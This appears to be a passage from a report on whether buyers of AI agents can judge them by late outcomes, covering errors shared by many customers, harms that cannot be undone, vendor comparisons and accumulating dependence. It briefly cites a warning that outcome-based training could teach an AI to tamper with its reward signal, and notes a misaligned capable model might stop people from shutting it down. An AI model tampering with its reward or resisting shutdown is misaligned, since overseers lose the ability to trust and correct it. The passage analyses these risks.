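### Whether buyers would find out in time

People usually notice bad results eventually, so buyers can wait for the results of an AI's plan instead of having to judge the plan itself. For example, an investor could give an AI money to start a business and reward it only if the business makes a profit and then passes a year of checks by accountants and lawyers.

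This works less well when many buyers share an error. Suppose most payments companies follow the same agent's advice, and the recommended design costs each of them 15% more to run. After a few years the higher cost will seem normal. The companies available for a comparison group will have made the same mistake, so the estimated loss will be close to zero. Finding out eventually also helps little when the harm can't be undone. If the design exposes customers' card details to thieves, discovering the flaw won't make those details secret again.

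Vendors have commercial reasons to collect late results, and they can see more than any single customer. One company would not notice a 1% loss, but a vendor with several thousand customers might detect it by giving a random half of them a different version of the agent. If every customer gets the same advice, the vendor has nothing to compare it with. Late data also mostly helps future customers, rather than those who have already made an irreversible choice.

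Redwood Research expects commercial pressure to reduce failures that are easy to notice and measure, but is more sceptical that it will reduce other failures. Redwood also warns that training on late results could teach a capable AI to tamper with whatever determines its reward.

Many decisions are reversible, and staged delegation limits how much a buyer can lose at once. But even reversible decisions can become hard to undo as they accumulate. After 80 of them, the engineers who understood the old program may have left, and later choices will depend on earlier ones. Switching vendors won't help if every vendor's model has the same fault.

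For the payments company, this is mainly a reason to expect some costs it won't notice. A developer deciding whether to deploy a far more capable model has more to lose, because a misaligned one might be able to stop people from shutting it down.
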